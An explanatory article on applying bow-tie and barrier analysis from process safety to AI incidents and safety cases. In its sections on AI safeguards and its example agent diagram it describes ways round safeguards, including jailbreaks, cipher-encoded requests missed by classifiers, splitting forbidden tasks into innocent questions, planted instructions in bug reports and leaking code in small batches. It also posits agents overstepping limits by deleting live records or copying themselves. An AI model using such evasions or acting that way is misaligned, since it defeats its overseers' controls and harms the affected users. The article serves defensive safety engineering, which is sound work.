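# Bow-tie and barrier analysis of AI incidents: finding which safeguard failed

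## Bow-tie diagrams, barriers and safeguard claims

A bow-tie diagram shows how people could lose control of something dangerous, what harm could follow, and which safeguards are meant to prevent either. Engineers in the chemical and oil industries usually draw one before anything has gone wrong. After an accident, investigators use barrier-based incident analysis to establish what each safeguard did. Both methods apply to accidents with artificial intelligence (AI), where developers also rely on several safeguards at once.

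In an invented case, a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, to clear out an old test database. The agent connects to the wrong server and deletes the live customer records. Four safeguards should have prevented this or limited the damage. The developer had trained the model to ask before deleting anything, the agent's account should have had no access to live servers, and a second AI model was checking the agent's commands for dangerous ones. The company also copied its records every night, so staff could restore everything by lunchtime except the last nine hours of orders. Investigators need to know which safeguards failed, and what the developer had promised about each of them when arguing that the agent was safe to use. Knowing only that the AI made a mistake would not help anyone prevent the next incident.

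### The parts of the diagram

A hazard is a thing or activity that can do harm if people lose control over it, such as the petrol in a tank at a chemical plant.

A bow-tie diagram has a circle in the middle for the top event, the moment when control is lost. In this example, petrol overflows the tank. The hazard is in a box just above the circle. On the left are the threats, the possible causes of the top event. One is a delivery larger than the free space in the tank, and another is a level gauge that sticks during filling, so the operator keeps pumping. The consequences, on the right, are the harmful outcomes that could follow. The spilt petrol could catch fire or run into the river beside the plant. Lines connect each threat to the circle and the circle to each consequence, forming the bow-tie shape that gives the diagram its name.

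A barrier is a measure, drawn on a line of the diagram, that can by itself stop or limit that path. This is a stricter requirement than the everyday word "safeguard" suggests. Prevention barriers stand between a threat and the top event. The line from the oversized delivery has two prevention barriers. The operator works out the free space before opening the valve, and a high-level trip, a separate sensor near the rim, shuts the inlet valve automatically. The line from the stuck gauge has only the trip. Mitigation barriers stand between the top event and a consequence. A wall around the tank keeps spilt petrol out of the river, and a foam system can put out a fire.

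Dirt on the trip's sensor is a degradation factor, a condition that weakens a barrier without itself causing the top event. The dirt stops the trip from preventing an overfill when an oversized delivery arrives. The diagram shows the dirt below the trip, next to what the plant does about it, such as testing the sensor monthly. Older texts call a degradation factor an "escalation factor". McCulloch (2017), in *Learning from Incidents*, gives the example of an electric door that stops working in a power cut, with a backup generator as the remedy, and advises engineers to draw only real weaknesses rather than every conceivable way a barrier might fail.

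The person drawing the diagram partly decides which point counts as the loss of control. McCulloch puts the top event just before any damage occurs and admits that the choice is largely subjective and pragmatic. Trbojevic (2008), in *Optimising hazard management by workforce engagement and supervision*, a report for Britain's Health and Safety Executive, allows some harm to have occurred by that point. The choice affects where barriers appear in the diagram. If the engineer picks "petrol rises above the normal maximum" as the top event, the high-level trip moves from the left side to the right, because it now acts after control has been lost.

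### Fault trees and event trees

The bow-tie joins two older diagrams. A fault tree starts from an unwanted event, called the top event, and works backwards through the failures that could produce it, using AND where several must happen together and OR where any one is enough. An event tree starts from the same event and works forwards, splitting at each safeguard into a branch where it works and a branch where it fails. Pilkington explains in *How to Use Bow Tie Diagrams* that the two share the top event, so an engineer can join them there.

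This example uses invented numbers to show what the join contains. Suppose oversized deliveries arrive twice a year, the operator's check misses one in ten of them, and the trip fails one in every hundred times it is needed (its probability of failure on demand). This path then produces 2 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.002 spills a year. If the gauge also sticks during filling once in ten years, and only the trip can then prevent a spill, that adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 spills a year. The fault tree total is 0.003 spills a year, or about one every 330 years. In the event tree, if the wall leaks in one spill out of fifty, petrol reaches the river 0.003 × 0.02 = 0.00006 times a year.

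A bow-tie usually shows none of this arithmetic. *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from two industry bodies, the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) and the Energy Institute (EI), explains the underlying logic. Each barrier stands for "something calls on the barrier AND the barrier fails", and an unwritten OR connects the threats. The diagram also leaves out the branches where a barrier succeeds and the sequence stops, as well as conditions that are not barriers, such as wind direction. Operators and managers can read the resulting diagram without training in risk analysis.

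Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the barriers fail independently, and two boxes on a line look independent even when they aren't. Suppose the plant had wired the trip to the operator's own gauge. A stuck gauge would then disable the trip as well, and that alone would cause a spill every ten years. The total would rise from 0.003 to 0.102 spills a year, 34 times as many, but the diagram would show the same boxes. This is called a common-cause failure, in which several barriers fail for the same reason. CCPS and EI give late or underfunded maintenance as another source of it, and warn that a diagram crowded with weak or dependent barriers can create a false sense of security.

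### Where the method came from

The idea of a barrier is older than the bow-tie diagram. *Drawings, Posters and Metaphors in Safety Science* (Swuste, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Lewis DeBlois treated hazards as equivalent to energy in a 1926 book. *Safety barriers* (Sklet, 2006) credits the psychologist James Gibson with pioneering the energy model of accidents in 1961 and William Haddon with developing it into ten prevention strategies. In this model, people are harmed when energy, from a moving car or a tank of fuel, reaches them, and a barrier is whatever stands between the energy and its target. The scheme of hazard, barrier and target fits an AI agent's access to a database well enough, although that access is not energy in the physical sense.

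The best-known picture of barriers is the Swiss cheese model of the British psychologist James Reason. The slices stand for layers of defence and the holes for their weaknesses. The holes open, close and move about, and an accident happens when they line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the drawing to a sketch that Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall made on a napkin in a pub in 1987. Wreathall drew the overlapping planes, and Reason recalled adding the holes. Reason published the first version in his 1990 book *Human Error*. The comparison to cheese came from Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety official, in the early 1990s, and the version most familiar today appeared in the *British Medical Journal* in 2000.

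The Swiss cheese model is popular but imprecise. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005) reports a survey of health professionals who said they were comfortable with the model. Most read a slice as a protective barrier, but only 30% recognised that someone's error in the moment could be one of the holes. Larouzee and Le Coze report an objection from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson that the model assumes barriers are independent and holes line up partly by chance. The second assumption matters for AI because, while holes may line up by chance in a hospital, a person trying to trick an AI model into a forbidden answer looks for them deliberately. The bow-tie at least gives each threat its own line and barriers, so an analyst can draw the deliberate attacker separately from the careless user.

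The origin of the bow-tie is less clear. The usual account, given by CCPS and EI among others, is that it first appeared in notes from the British chemical company ICI for a lecture at the University of Queensland, which Pilkington dates to 1979. IChemE's *ICI's Chemical Engineers and their Colleagues*, a 2017 history that draws on participants' memories, corrects this account on two points. James Hawksley, later ICI's process safety adviser, remembered David Gill presenting the technique on an internal ICI course in 1975. The 1979 notes came from that course, and staff at Queensland received them only in 2007. Hawksley's recollection, four decades old, is not strong evidence for the year 1975, but the history explains how notes from an ICI course came to carry the university's name.

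Shell adopted the method on a large scale. In the second half of the 1980s it paid Reason, at Manchester, and the psychologist Willem Wagenaar, at Leiden, to find out why people kept dying in its operations. *Safety management systems from Three Mile Island to Piper Alpha* (Swuste, Groeneweg and colleagues, 2017) reports that the project was named Tripod after a three-legged dog in Gabon. It led first to Tripod Delta, which looks for organisational weaknesses before an accident, and then to Tripod Beta, a procedure for investigating one afterwards. In 1988 the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry found that safety management in the industry was too fragmented for such complex plants, and many companies began to review their own. Derek Griffiths of ICI recalled that he and Gill showed the bow-tie in 1991 to Shell staff in the Netherlands,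 who had apparently not seen it before. Shell later built bow-tie software called THESIS, and by the end of the 1990s the diagrams were common in other companies too.

### Reading an accident barrier by barrier

Shell thus had one method for anticipating accidents and another for investigating them. The two can be used together because both are built on barriers. Trbojevic describes an accident on an offshore installation that shows what the second method adds.

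A crane was lowering loads onto a deck area that the driver could only partly see. The designers had recognised the danger and put a camera on the crane, but it was broken that day and a spare part was on order. In place of the camera, a banksman (a worker who guides the driver) had to be present during every lift, and no more than two people could be in the area. The banksman told the driver that two people were working there, out of sight, and was then called away. Two workers from another company walked into the visible part. The driver assumed they were the two the banksman had mentioned and went ahead with the lift. The load came down on the two people the driver could not see, killing one of them.

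Barrier analysis is more useful than stopping at "Crane Driver Error", the heading Trbojevic gives this incident, because it identifies things the operator of the installation can change. The camera was out of action, the banksman was gone, and nobody enforced the limit on numbers. More fundamentally, no control made the lifting stop when the banksman left.

McCulloch proposes also attaching every such finding to the matching barrier on the company's bow-tie. We can learn little about high-level trips in general from one overfilled tank, but findings from many tanks over several years show how the trips perform in practice. The company can then compare that performance with what it assumed when it drew the diagram.

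### Safety cases and safeguard claims

Readers can look for those assumptions in an AI system's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power and aviation have used safety cases for decades. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, explain that they arose after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics began to doubt that following fixed design rules made a plant safe. A company that writes a safety case has to argue that the system is safe, not only that it follows design rules, and readers should presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them.

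Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objective defines "safe enough"; in their illustration, the yearly chance that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths must be below one in ten million. The argument is a hierarchy of claims that together imply the objective. The evidence, such as test results, supports the claims. The scope sets the conditions under which the safety case holds, including who can use the system and which safeguards are running.

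A safeguard claim is a statement in the safety case about one barrier, for example that it is in place or that it stops a given share of attempts. Some safeguard claims read like background. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the description of the system mentions that an AI assistant will monitor activity and report suspected misuse to staff. If the developer's conclusion depends on that monitor, the statement is a safeguard claim. These claims matter more as models improve. A developer can argue that a weak model is unable to cause a catastrophe, but once that is no longer true, Buhl and colleagues expect the argument to rest on effective safeguards or on the model's tendency to avoid harm.

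A finding about a barrier is therefore also a finding about a claim. In the example of the deleted customer records, the developer's safety case might have covered all four safeguards and stated that the agent's account could not reach live servers. If investigators find that it could, the claim was false on the day of the incident, and any part of the argument that relied on it needs to be reviewed.

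The monitoring model is harder to judge. Suppose the claim was that it catches 95% of destructive commands. A monitor that meets this claim still misses one in twenty on average, so missing this command does not refute it. If the logs contain three misses in ten such commands, that is evidence against the claim, because with a true catch rate of 95% and independent misses, three or more would occur only about 1% of the time.

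The nightly backup worked as the developer had described, and the company still lost nine hours of orders. The claim about the barrier was true, but it was wrong to infer from it that the loss would be tolerable. If the safety case covered only work on test systems with no connection to live ones, the company was using the agent outside that scope, and the developer had promised nothing about this use.

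Safety cases would benefit from being checked against incidents. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners think they do, and that critics say they give false assurance. An incident can expose a weak claim that the tests in a safety case missed, because the developer chooses those tests but not the conditions of the incident.

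## Drawing a bow-tie for an AI system

To judge a safeguard, investigators need to know which path it was supposed to block, and a bow-tie records that. Ideally, the developer drew one before the incident. If investigators have to draw it afterwards, they should include other ways of losing control as well as the one that occurred.

Manton, Johnson and colleagues (2017), in *Standardisation of Bow Tie Methodology and Terminology via a CCPS/EI Book*, start a bow-tie with the hazard, then add the top event, consequences, threats, barriers and finally degradation factors. They put consequences before threats because a team can define the causes more easily once it has agreed how bad the event could be. They also advise against drawing a bow-tie alone at a screen. A group drawing one for an AI agent might include the engineers who built the agent, the staff who use it and someone from security.

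### The hazard and the top event

If the hazard is described vaguely, the diagram will be vague too. Manton and colleagues reject "LPG" (liquefied petroleum gas) in favour of "storing 50 tons of LPG in a bullet", which is a type of pressure tank. "Advanced AI" is just as vague. A better description is "a model that can find and exploit software flaws, open to anyone with an email address", which specifies the danger and who has access to it. A high score on a hacking test does not fully describe the hazard. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) point out that a capability is only a source of risk, and that the harm also depends on who is attacking and what the target is.

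Choosing the top event takes more thought. Energy Safety Canada's *A Barrier Focused Approach* (2016), a guide for oil and gas companies, gives a rule of thumb: several threats should be able to cause the top event, it should be able to lead to several consequences, and people should still have a chance to prevent major damage. The choice can move a barrier from one side of the diagram to the other, as with the petrol tank's high-level trip, and according to the guide there is no single right answer. McLeod and Randle (2017) report in *The CIEHF White Paper on Human Factors in Barrier Management* that companies often place the top event too far to the right, when the harm is already close.

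For misuse of an AI model, the top event could be "the model produces prohibited help", such as instructions for breaking into a hospital's network, or "a malicious user obtains usable help". Suppose a model writes 1,000 prohibited answers in a month and a filter on its output blocks 980 of them. Of the 20 that get through, 17 go to curious people or contain errors that make them useless, and three give an attacker working help. With the first top event, the developer lost control 1,000 times, and the filter is a mitigation barrier that stopped 98% of the answers. With the second, the developer lost control three times, and the filter is a prevention barrier.

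A developer has good reasons to choose "the model produces prohibited help" as the top event. It can count prohibited answers from its own records, but it usually cannot tell who is malicious or whether the help worked, and it can do little once an attacker has working instructions. However, this choice leaves out an important path in which an attacker splits a forbidden task into twenty innocent questions and combines the answers, so the model never produces anything prohibited. A diagram with "a malicious user obtains usable help" as its top event can include this path. A developer worried about such attackers can draw two diagrams, using the consequence in the first as the top event in the second.

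For an AI agent, the top event is usually defined as either "the agent takes an unauthorised action" or "the agent reaches a system outside its limits". Suppose an agent tries to connect to a payroll server and a firewall blocks it. Under the first definition, the attempt was already a loss of control, and the firewall limited the damage. Under the second, the firewall prevented the top event, so the incident is a near miss.

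The two choices also cover different accidents. An agent with proper access to a customer database may delete the wrong table. A diagram about outside systems would miss this accident because the agent crossed no boundary. Or an operator may tell an agent to test "every machine on the network", which turns out to include a supplier's machine. People could disagree about whether the operator authorised that test, but anyone can see from the connection records that the agent reached the supplier's machine. "Unauthorised action" therefore works as a top event only if someone wrote down what the agent was allowed to do. "Outside its limits" needs only a list of permitted systems, which is easier to produce and check.

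### Consequences and threats

Manton and colleagues advise teams to write down the worst credible outcome if no mitigation barrier existed, in enough detail to suggest what might reduce it. For example, "data loss" is too general, but "the company permanently loses a week of customer orders" suggests making backups and how often to make them.

A threat must be specific, and it must be enough to cause the top event on its own if no barrier is in place. A failed barrier is not enough. Manton and colleagues give the example of a car whose brakes fail while it is parked in a garage. Nothing happens, because the threat is driving at speed and the brakes are a barrier against it. Similarly, a threat for an AI system might be "the agent looks for a missing file on other machines" rather than "the sandbox has a gap", because a gap does nothing until something goes through it. Energy Safety Canada's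 reason for this rule is that when a team writes a failed control as a threat, the control itself disappears from the diagram.

CCPS and EI apply the same reasoning to human error. When someone proposes human error as a threat, they suggest asking which barrier it would defeat and drawing it as a degradation factor under that barrier. This advice needs adapting for AI because an AI agent can itself start the dangerous action, whereas in a chemical plant the hazard is the petrol and people operate many of the barriers. If an agent picks the wrong server while clearing out old files, that mistake is a threat, but if a second model is supposed to check the agent's commands and misreads one, that mistake is a degradation factor. Both entries need to describe the specific mistake, because "model error" is too vague.

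### Tests for a barrier

CCPS and EI set three tests. A barrier must be effective, independent and auditable:

- **Effective** means that a prevention barrier can stop the threat by itself. A mitigation barrier need only reduce the harm.
- **Independent** means, in the glossary from CCPS, that no significant shared weakness would degrade two barriers on the same path at once. Manton and colleagues add that a barrier must also be independent of the threat it is meant to stop.
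- **Auditable** means that someone can check whether the barrier works, against a stated standard of performance.

An active barrier must detect the problem, decide what to do and act to stop it. Software, people or both can carry out these steps. A passive barrier, such as the wall around a petrol tank, works simply by being there.

An effective barrier can still fail sometimes. A high-level trip that fails once in a hundred demands is a barrier, because it stops the overfill whenever it works. But a barrier has to be reliable enough to depend on. McLeod and Randle, who leave this to judgement rather than set a numerical cut-off, give the example of a fire next to flammable stores. A strong wind in the right direction would keep the flames away, but nobody should rely on it blowing at the right moment. A barrier must also act in time to prevent the harm.

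Without such tests, people put too many barriers on the diagram. CCPS and EI reproduce a drilling contractor's bow-tie with 20 prevention and 32 mitigation "barriers", and estimate that a path from a threat normally has between one and five real ones. Most of the rest are useful activities, such as training, inspection and audit, that help keep a barrier in working order. They belong beside a degradation factor. The word "safeguard" can confuse readers of older texts, because Manton and colleagues use it only for these supporting measures, while people in AI use it for almost anything protective.

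Energy Safety Canada is less strict and allows a team to draw fire detection and firefighting as two controls if each has its own weaknesses to manage, even though neither puts out a fire without the other. That may suit a planning workshop, but it is a poor basis for an investigation. If an alarm rings and nobody responds, drawing two controls makes it look as if one safeguard worked and another failed, when the two together were a single safeguard that failed. An investigator can instead draw one barrier and list its parts underneath.

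These rules come from experienced engineers and are not settled science. CCPS and EI intend their handbook for use beyond process safety, but published it in a series for methods that industry has not yet agreed on.

### Testing common AI safeguards

**Refusal training** teaches a model to turn down forbidden requests. Energy Safety Canada observes that a training programme prevents nothing by itself, and that the control is a worker who knows what to do and does it. The box should therefore read "the model refuses the request", with the training listed as support. The threat is the malicious user's request, and a jailbreak, a prompt written to get past refusals, is a degradation factor. Refusal can be an effective barrier against people who ask directly. If skilled attackers get past it most of the time, it is too unreliable to count as a barrier against them. It is also a doubtful barrier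 against an agent's own mistakes, because the same model that chose the dangerous action has to reject it.

**Input and output classifiers** are separate models that label a user's request or the main model's answer as allowed or forbidden. A classifier counts as a barrier if a "forbidden" label blocks the text, but not if the label is only logged. An output classifier also fails to qualify if the service shows the answer word by word and the check runs only at the end, because the user has already read the text. Input and output classifiers count as two barriers only if no single weakness can defeat both. If they were trained on the same examples, both may miss a request written in a simple cipher, so the developer has to test for that.

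**Sandboxing** runs an agent's code in an environment where it can reach only certain files and systems. The sandbox is a passive barrier, like the wall around the tank, if the environment has no connection to anything else, but an active one if it relies on a firewall that checks each address against a list, because software then has to detect, decide and act. Sandboxing is easy to audit, because an engineer can try to connect from inside and see what happens. It fails the independence test if the agent has permission to change the firewall's rules.

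With **permission prompts**, software pauses the agent, a person decides whether to allow the action, and the software then carries it out or cancels it. This can work in principle, but McLeod and Randle warn that companies often expect too much of people. Their sample standard for a crane's overload alarm gives the driver one second to recognise the alarm and three to stop the crane, and the decision to stop must require no judgement. A permission prompt requires judgement every time, and someone who has already approved 200 harmless requests that day may not read a forty-line script before approving it. The developer should specify what the person sees and how long they have to decide, then plant dangerous requests and measure how many the person rejects.

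**Live monitoring** often detects a problem without stopping it. If an agent deletes a database in four seconds and an analyst opens the alert ten minutes later, the monitoring did not prevent the deletion, although the analyst may still limit what the agent does next. Monitoring becomes a complete barrier when an alert triggers software that halts the agent, or when a person can reliably respond in time.

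**Account bans** are actions, so they need another system to detect the user and someone or something to decide on the ban. A ban cannot take back the answer that led to the user's detection, but it can stop later answers, which matters if an attacker needs twenty of them over a week. The ease of opening a new account is a degradation factor.

**Red teaming** means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. It provides evidence about how well the barriers work and what needs repair. If testers get past a classifier in 30 of 1,000 attempts, the developer can estimate its failure rate against those attacks at 3%. Red teaming is not itself a barrier, because it usually takes place before release and so can't detect or block a real attack.

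An exception applies when the diagram covers the decision to release. Suppose the top event is "the company releases a model that gives prohibited help", and company rules block any release until the model passes a red-team test. The testers detect the problem, a manager decides not to release the model, and the release system withholds it. The barrier is the whole release check, including the power to block the release, so a red-team report that managers can ignore is not a barrier.

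**Interpretability** is the study of a model's internal computations. In the laboratory it produces evidence, as red teaming does. It can become part of a barrier if a detector reads those computations while the model is in use and software stops the model when the detector finds something suspicious. Interpretability then supplies the "detect" step.

### Bow-ties already proposed for AI

People have only recently begun using bow-ties for AI. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, reviewed methods from other industries and recommended bow-ties to companies trying to build AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. They liked the method's simplicity and its focus on controls. According to them, a 2022 piece by Chin used a bow-tie to map controls on the deployment of a harmful AI system.

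*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) catalogues measures that a team might consider for such a diagram. It includes any measure designed to lower risk, alone or in combination with others, which is a much looser criterion than the definition of a barrier. A team that copied the whole catalogue into a bow-tie would end up with something like the drilling contractor's diagram. The catalogue does place red teaming, auditing and interpretability under model evaluations, which fits their role as sources of evidence.

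In December 2025 Touzet and colleagues adapted the bow-tie and other older methods to AI, and argued that the resulting risk models should be used in safety cases. A bow-tie diagram can support a safety case only if its boxes are real barriers. Suppose a team draws one for loss of control over an AI agent and lists red teaming, limits on computing power and interpretability as prevention barriers. Red teaming fails the tests for the reasons above, and interpretability passes only as part of a live system that can stop the agent. A limit on computing power could pass if software enforces it and the threat needs more computing power than the limit allows, as when an agent tries to start hundreds of copies of itself. It would not stop an agent from deleting a database with one short command. The team's diagram might help with planning, but after an incident an investigator could not check every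 box to see whether it had held.

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers of AI agents at IBM for about an hour each and asked each one to draw a bow-tie for a risk their team had tried to reduce. The developers' controls included human oversight, limits on the agent's actions, access control, validation and data sanitisation. Access control and action limits can pass the tests when software outside the model enforces them. Human oversight passes if the person can stop the action in time. Validation (checking the agent's work) passes if a failed check blocks the result. Data sanitisation passes if it removes the dangerous material before the agent reads it or sends it on.

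Many of these teams also wrote rules into the prompt telling the agent what it must not do. Such rules are not independent of the threat, because the model that might misbehave is also the one that has to follow them. Eight of the 35 developers mentioned the risk that agents would break their rules, and one said that "the constraints [to the agent] are not really constraints".

Auditability is a wider problem. Lee and colleagues found that developers lacked reliable ways to assess whether their controls worked. Even a well-designed access control is hard to count as a barrier if nobody has a standard for it or a way to check it. The study relies on developers' accounts from one company, so it cannot show how often these controls fail. It does suggest that many teams could draw a bow-tie today but would struggle to show that the barriers in it work.

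### An illustrative diagram for a tool-using agent

The company, agent and figures in this example are invented. A software company lets an agent maintain twelve test servers overnight, fixing faults that customers describe in bug reports.

- **Hazard:** an agent that can run commands and move files on twelve test servers, with nobody watching each step.
- **Top event:** the agent connects to a system outside those twelve servers.
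- **Threats:**
  - *Wrong address:* the night's task list contains the address of a live server.
  - *Hidden instructions:* a bug report contains text telling the agent to upload files to an outside address.
  - *Missing file:* the agent cannot find a file it needs and looks for a copy on other machines.
- **Consequences:**
  - *Lost records:* the agent permanently deletes live customer records.
  - *Leaked code:* the agent sends the company's unreleased source code to a stranger.

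The first three barriers in the table are prevention barriers, in the order in which they act. The other three are mitigation barriers.

| Barrier | Path it blocks | How it detects, decides and acts | Degradation factor | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report filter | Hidden instructions | A classifier looks for commands aimed at the agent, and software withholds any report it flags | Commands in a language the developer never tested | Engineers test more languages each month |
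| Connection approval | All three threats | Software pauses any connection to an unlisted address, the on-call engineer decides, and software continues or cancels | Sixty requests a night, so the engineer stops reading them | Software groups repeated requests and plants dangerous ones as a check |
| Firewall | All three threats | The firewall compares each address with its own list and refuses the rest | An engineer opens an exception for an update and forgets to close it | Exceptions expire after 24 hours |
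| Database login | Lost records | The database rejects changes from anyone without a password, which the agent does not have | An administrator leaves the password in a file on a test server | Software scans for stored passwords every night |
| Backup | Lost records | Staff notice missing records, decide to restore them and load the previous night's copy | The backup job fails without an alert | Staff carry out a trial restore every month |
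| Transfer cut-off | Leaked code | Software counts the data going to unlisted addresses and closes the connection at one megabyte | The agent sends the code in many small batches | Software adds up transfers over 24 hours |

The on-call engineer can approve a connection but cannot open the firewall, which the network team controls with a separate list. This keeps the two barriers independent. If they shared a list, one wrong entry would let the agent past both.

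The diagram also shows that once the agent has reached an outside address, only the transfer cut-off protects the source code. At 40 characters a line, one megabyte holds about 25,000 lines, so the agent could send a small program in full before the connection closed. The cut-off only reduces leaks larger than that, so the company should either lower the limit or add another barrier.

The company has also red-teamed the agent, trained it to refuse harmful tasks and written "use only the test servers" in its prompt, but none of these measures has a box in the diagram. The red-team results are evidence of how well the barriers withstand the attacks the testers tried. The training and the prompt may make the threats less frequent, but both depend on the good behaviour of the agent the barriers are meant to contain.

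## Linking each barrier to a claim in the safety case

The diagram for the overnight agent lists six barriers but leaves out what the company claimed about them. Those claims are in the safety case, which may not name the barriers. Suppose the safety case states that "the agent cannot affect live systems". One night an engineer leaves an exception open in the firewall, and the agent connects to a live database, which rejects its commands because the agent has no password. The firewall failed, but it is unclear whether the claim was false. The company can argue that nothing on the live system changed, while a critic can argue that the agent should never have reached the database.

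The company could have settled this in advance by writing "the agent cannot connect to live systems" next to the firewall and "the agent cannot change live records" next to the database login. The incident would then have disproved the first claim but not the second. Anyone who makes these links after an incident already knows which answer suits them. Making them early also exposes barriers that have no standard to meet because they lack a claim, and claims that may be unsupported because they lack a barrier.

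### Safety architectures at NASA

Engineers at NASA built such links to get permission for drone flights, which the US aviation regulator approved. Denney, Pai and Whiteside's *Model-driven Development of Safety Architectures* describes the safety case for a fleet of small drones, some of them flying out of their pilots' sight, in airspace that low-flying aircraft might enter. The safety case contained several overlapping bow-ties. In one, the top event was a crewed aircraft entering the drones' airspace, and a possible consequence was that a drone and the aircraft came too close. In another, the aircraft's entry was a threat, and coming too close was the top event. If engineers maintain such diagrams separately, they can update a barrier in one and forget to update it in the other.

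Denney and colleagues therefore keep a single list of events and barriers, and a network for each hazard that connects them. They call this a safety architecture, and each bow-tie shows part of it. Their software links each hazard to a structured argument and records who is responsible for each control, meaning a device or action that forms part of a barrier. It can also show every threat and consequence that depends on a given barrier. This would help an AI company that uses one output classifier against both cyberattacks and weapons research. If the classifier failed in a cyber incident, the company could see which claims about weapons also relied on it.

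*Making a Risk Informed Safety Case for Small Unmanned Aircraft System Operations*, by Clothier, Denney and Pai, extends the argument down to individual barriers. The argument has five levels: the whole operation, each consequence, each path to that consequence, each barrier on the path and each control within the barrier. For example, the claim that the operators can manage an intruding aircraft depends on the claims that surveillance gives early enough warning and that the drones can then move out of the way. If the radar misses an aircraft, an investigator can follow the argument up from the radar to the claim about collisions.

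The approved drone case did not use these five levels, so the regulator's approval is not evidence that the levels work. Clothier and colleagues found that not every barrier needs a detailed argument. They concentrate on paths with only one barrier and on places where the claim that barriers are independent needs justification.

### Barrier integrity in a taxiing aircraft

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) defines barrier integrity as "the probability that a barrier or control is not breached", meaning the probability that it does its job in the stated conditions. A high-level trip that fails once in a hundred demands has an integrity of 0.99. The earlier drone paper uses "integrity" to mean the opposite, the likelihood of a dangerous breach, so readers should check which meaning a document uses.

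One example is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from optical sensors, and a controller keeps it near the centreline. The bow-tie covers taxiing at 25 knots on a wet runway at dusk, in poor visibility and without a crosswind. The top event is that the aircraft strays too far from the centreline, and the consequence is that it runs off the side of the runway. One threat is a controller fault that steers the aircraft away from the centreline, and another is runway markings that are hard to see.

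The four prevention barriers are runtime monitoring, controller failover, redundancy, and perception failover, which disengages the neural network. The only recovery (or mitigation) barrier is emergency braking. Judging by its name, runtime monitoring only detects a problem, so under the CCPS and EI tests it would be only part of a barrier. NASA's definition is looser and requires only that a barrier contribute to reducing the risk.

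In Denney and Pai's illustrative figures, the perception failover failed in eight of 32 flight tests, giving it an integrity of 0.75. The safety argument works backwards from the consequence, running off the runway. That risk is acceptable if the barriers are "operational and effective" and the threats occur as often as stated. If the markings were hidden twice as often as the engineers assumed, the second condition would fail and the risk would rise, even if every barrier worked as claimed.

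### The claims a barrier needs

"Operational and effective" contains two separate claims, and a barrier needs a third about the threats it can deal with:

- The barrier is in place. It is installed and running whenever the hazard is present. Clothier and colleagues call the probability of this "availability", and point out that a control can be unavailable without having failed, such as one that does not work at night.
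- The barrier works at a stated rate when something calls on it. This is its integrity.
- The barrier covers the threats on its path. The threat cannot take a form that the barrier misses by design, or a route around it.

A fourth claim, about the barriers as a set, is that they fail independently. This grouping of claims combines ideas from the NASA papers and the barrier tests from process safety, but does not appear in this form in any of them.

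A barrier can satisfy one of these claims and fall short on the others. Suppose an output classifier catches 95% of the forbidden answers it reads. It is running for only 98% of answers, because the service keeps answering when the classifier crashes. It also reads only text, and 10% of forbidden answers are images. If these shortfalls are unrelated, the classifier stops 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 84%, of forbidden answers. The developer's claim of a 95% catch rate is true, but 16% of forbidden answers get through, about three times the 5% a reader would expect. Each shortfall needs a different repair. The state that investigators assign to the barrier determines which claim an incident counts against.

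A claim that two barriers are independent needs its own evidence, because testing each one separately shows little about how often they fail together. Suppose testers try 1,000 attacks, of which 100 get past the model's refusals and 100 would get past the output classifier. If the two fail independently, about ten attacks should defeat both. If 60 do, the claim of independence is false, even though each barrier stops 90% of attacks as claimed. Clothier and colleagues give four arguments that surveillance and avoidance are independent, including that they use different data and different implementations. A developer with two classifiers could likewise show that it trained them on different examples and from different base models.

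### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how such claims might look for an AI assistant. Its hypothetical developer has a model that could help a novice (someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000) cause large-scale harm. The case centers on how much time a novice would have to spend getting past the safeguards. This measure suits misuse better than a simple catch rate because an attacker who fails can keep trying.

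To measure how long it takes to get harmful help despite the safeguards, experts write a set of requests that represent the steps towards a given harm. A paid red team then tries to get useful answers, and the developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the model would give without safeguards. Each tester's results form a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent. Banning testers would interrupt the test, so the developer tells them when they would have been banned and adds time to their score. A second red team works out how much time to add by trying to get round the identity checks that make it hard to open a new account.

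The developer next converts time into risk. Let *r* be the number of requests a novice makes, *Q* the number they would make per day without safeguards, and *E(r)* the number of days needed to evade the safeguards for all *r* requests. The work takes *r/Q* days without safeguards, and reaching the same chance of success with them takes *r/Q + E(r)* days. For example, 60 requests at two a day take 30 days. If evasion adds half a day per request, they take 60 days, and a novice who gives up after 30 days completes only half the requests.

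The expected harm per year is then:

*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from each success, *p(t)* is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. To find the risk that the assistant adds, the developer subtracts the harm it would expect without the assistant.

The table links the safeguards to the claims in this safety case, taking "a malicious user obtains usable help" as the top event.

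| Safeguard | Place in the bow-tie | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Support for a prevention barrier, the model's refusal | The main red-team test does not overstate the time needed for evasion |
| Input and output classifiers | Prevention barriers | The same claim about the main test |
| Account bans and identity checks | A prevention barrier against later requests, with the checks as support | The developer has not overstated the time that bans cost an attacker |
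| Daily patching of known jailbreaks | Support for refusals and classifiers | The safeguards in the test were a fair or cautious stand-in for those in use |
| Payments for reported jailbreaks | Source of evidence | The developer corrects the system within a month of seeing the risk rise towards the limit |

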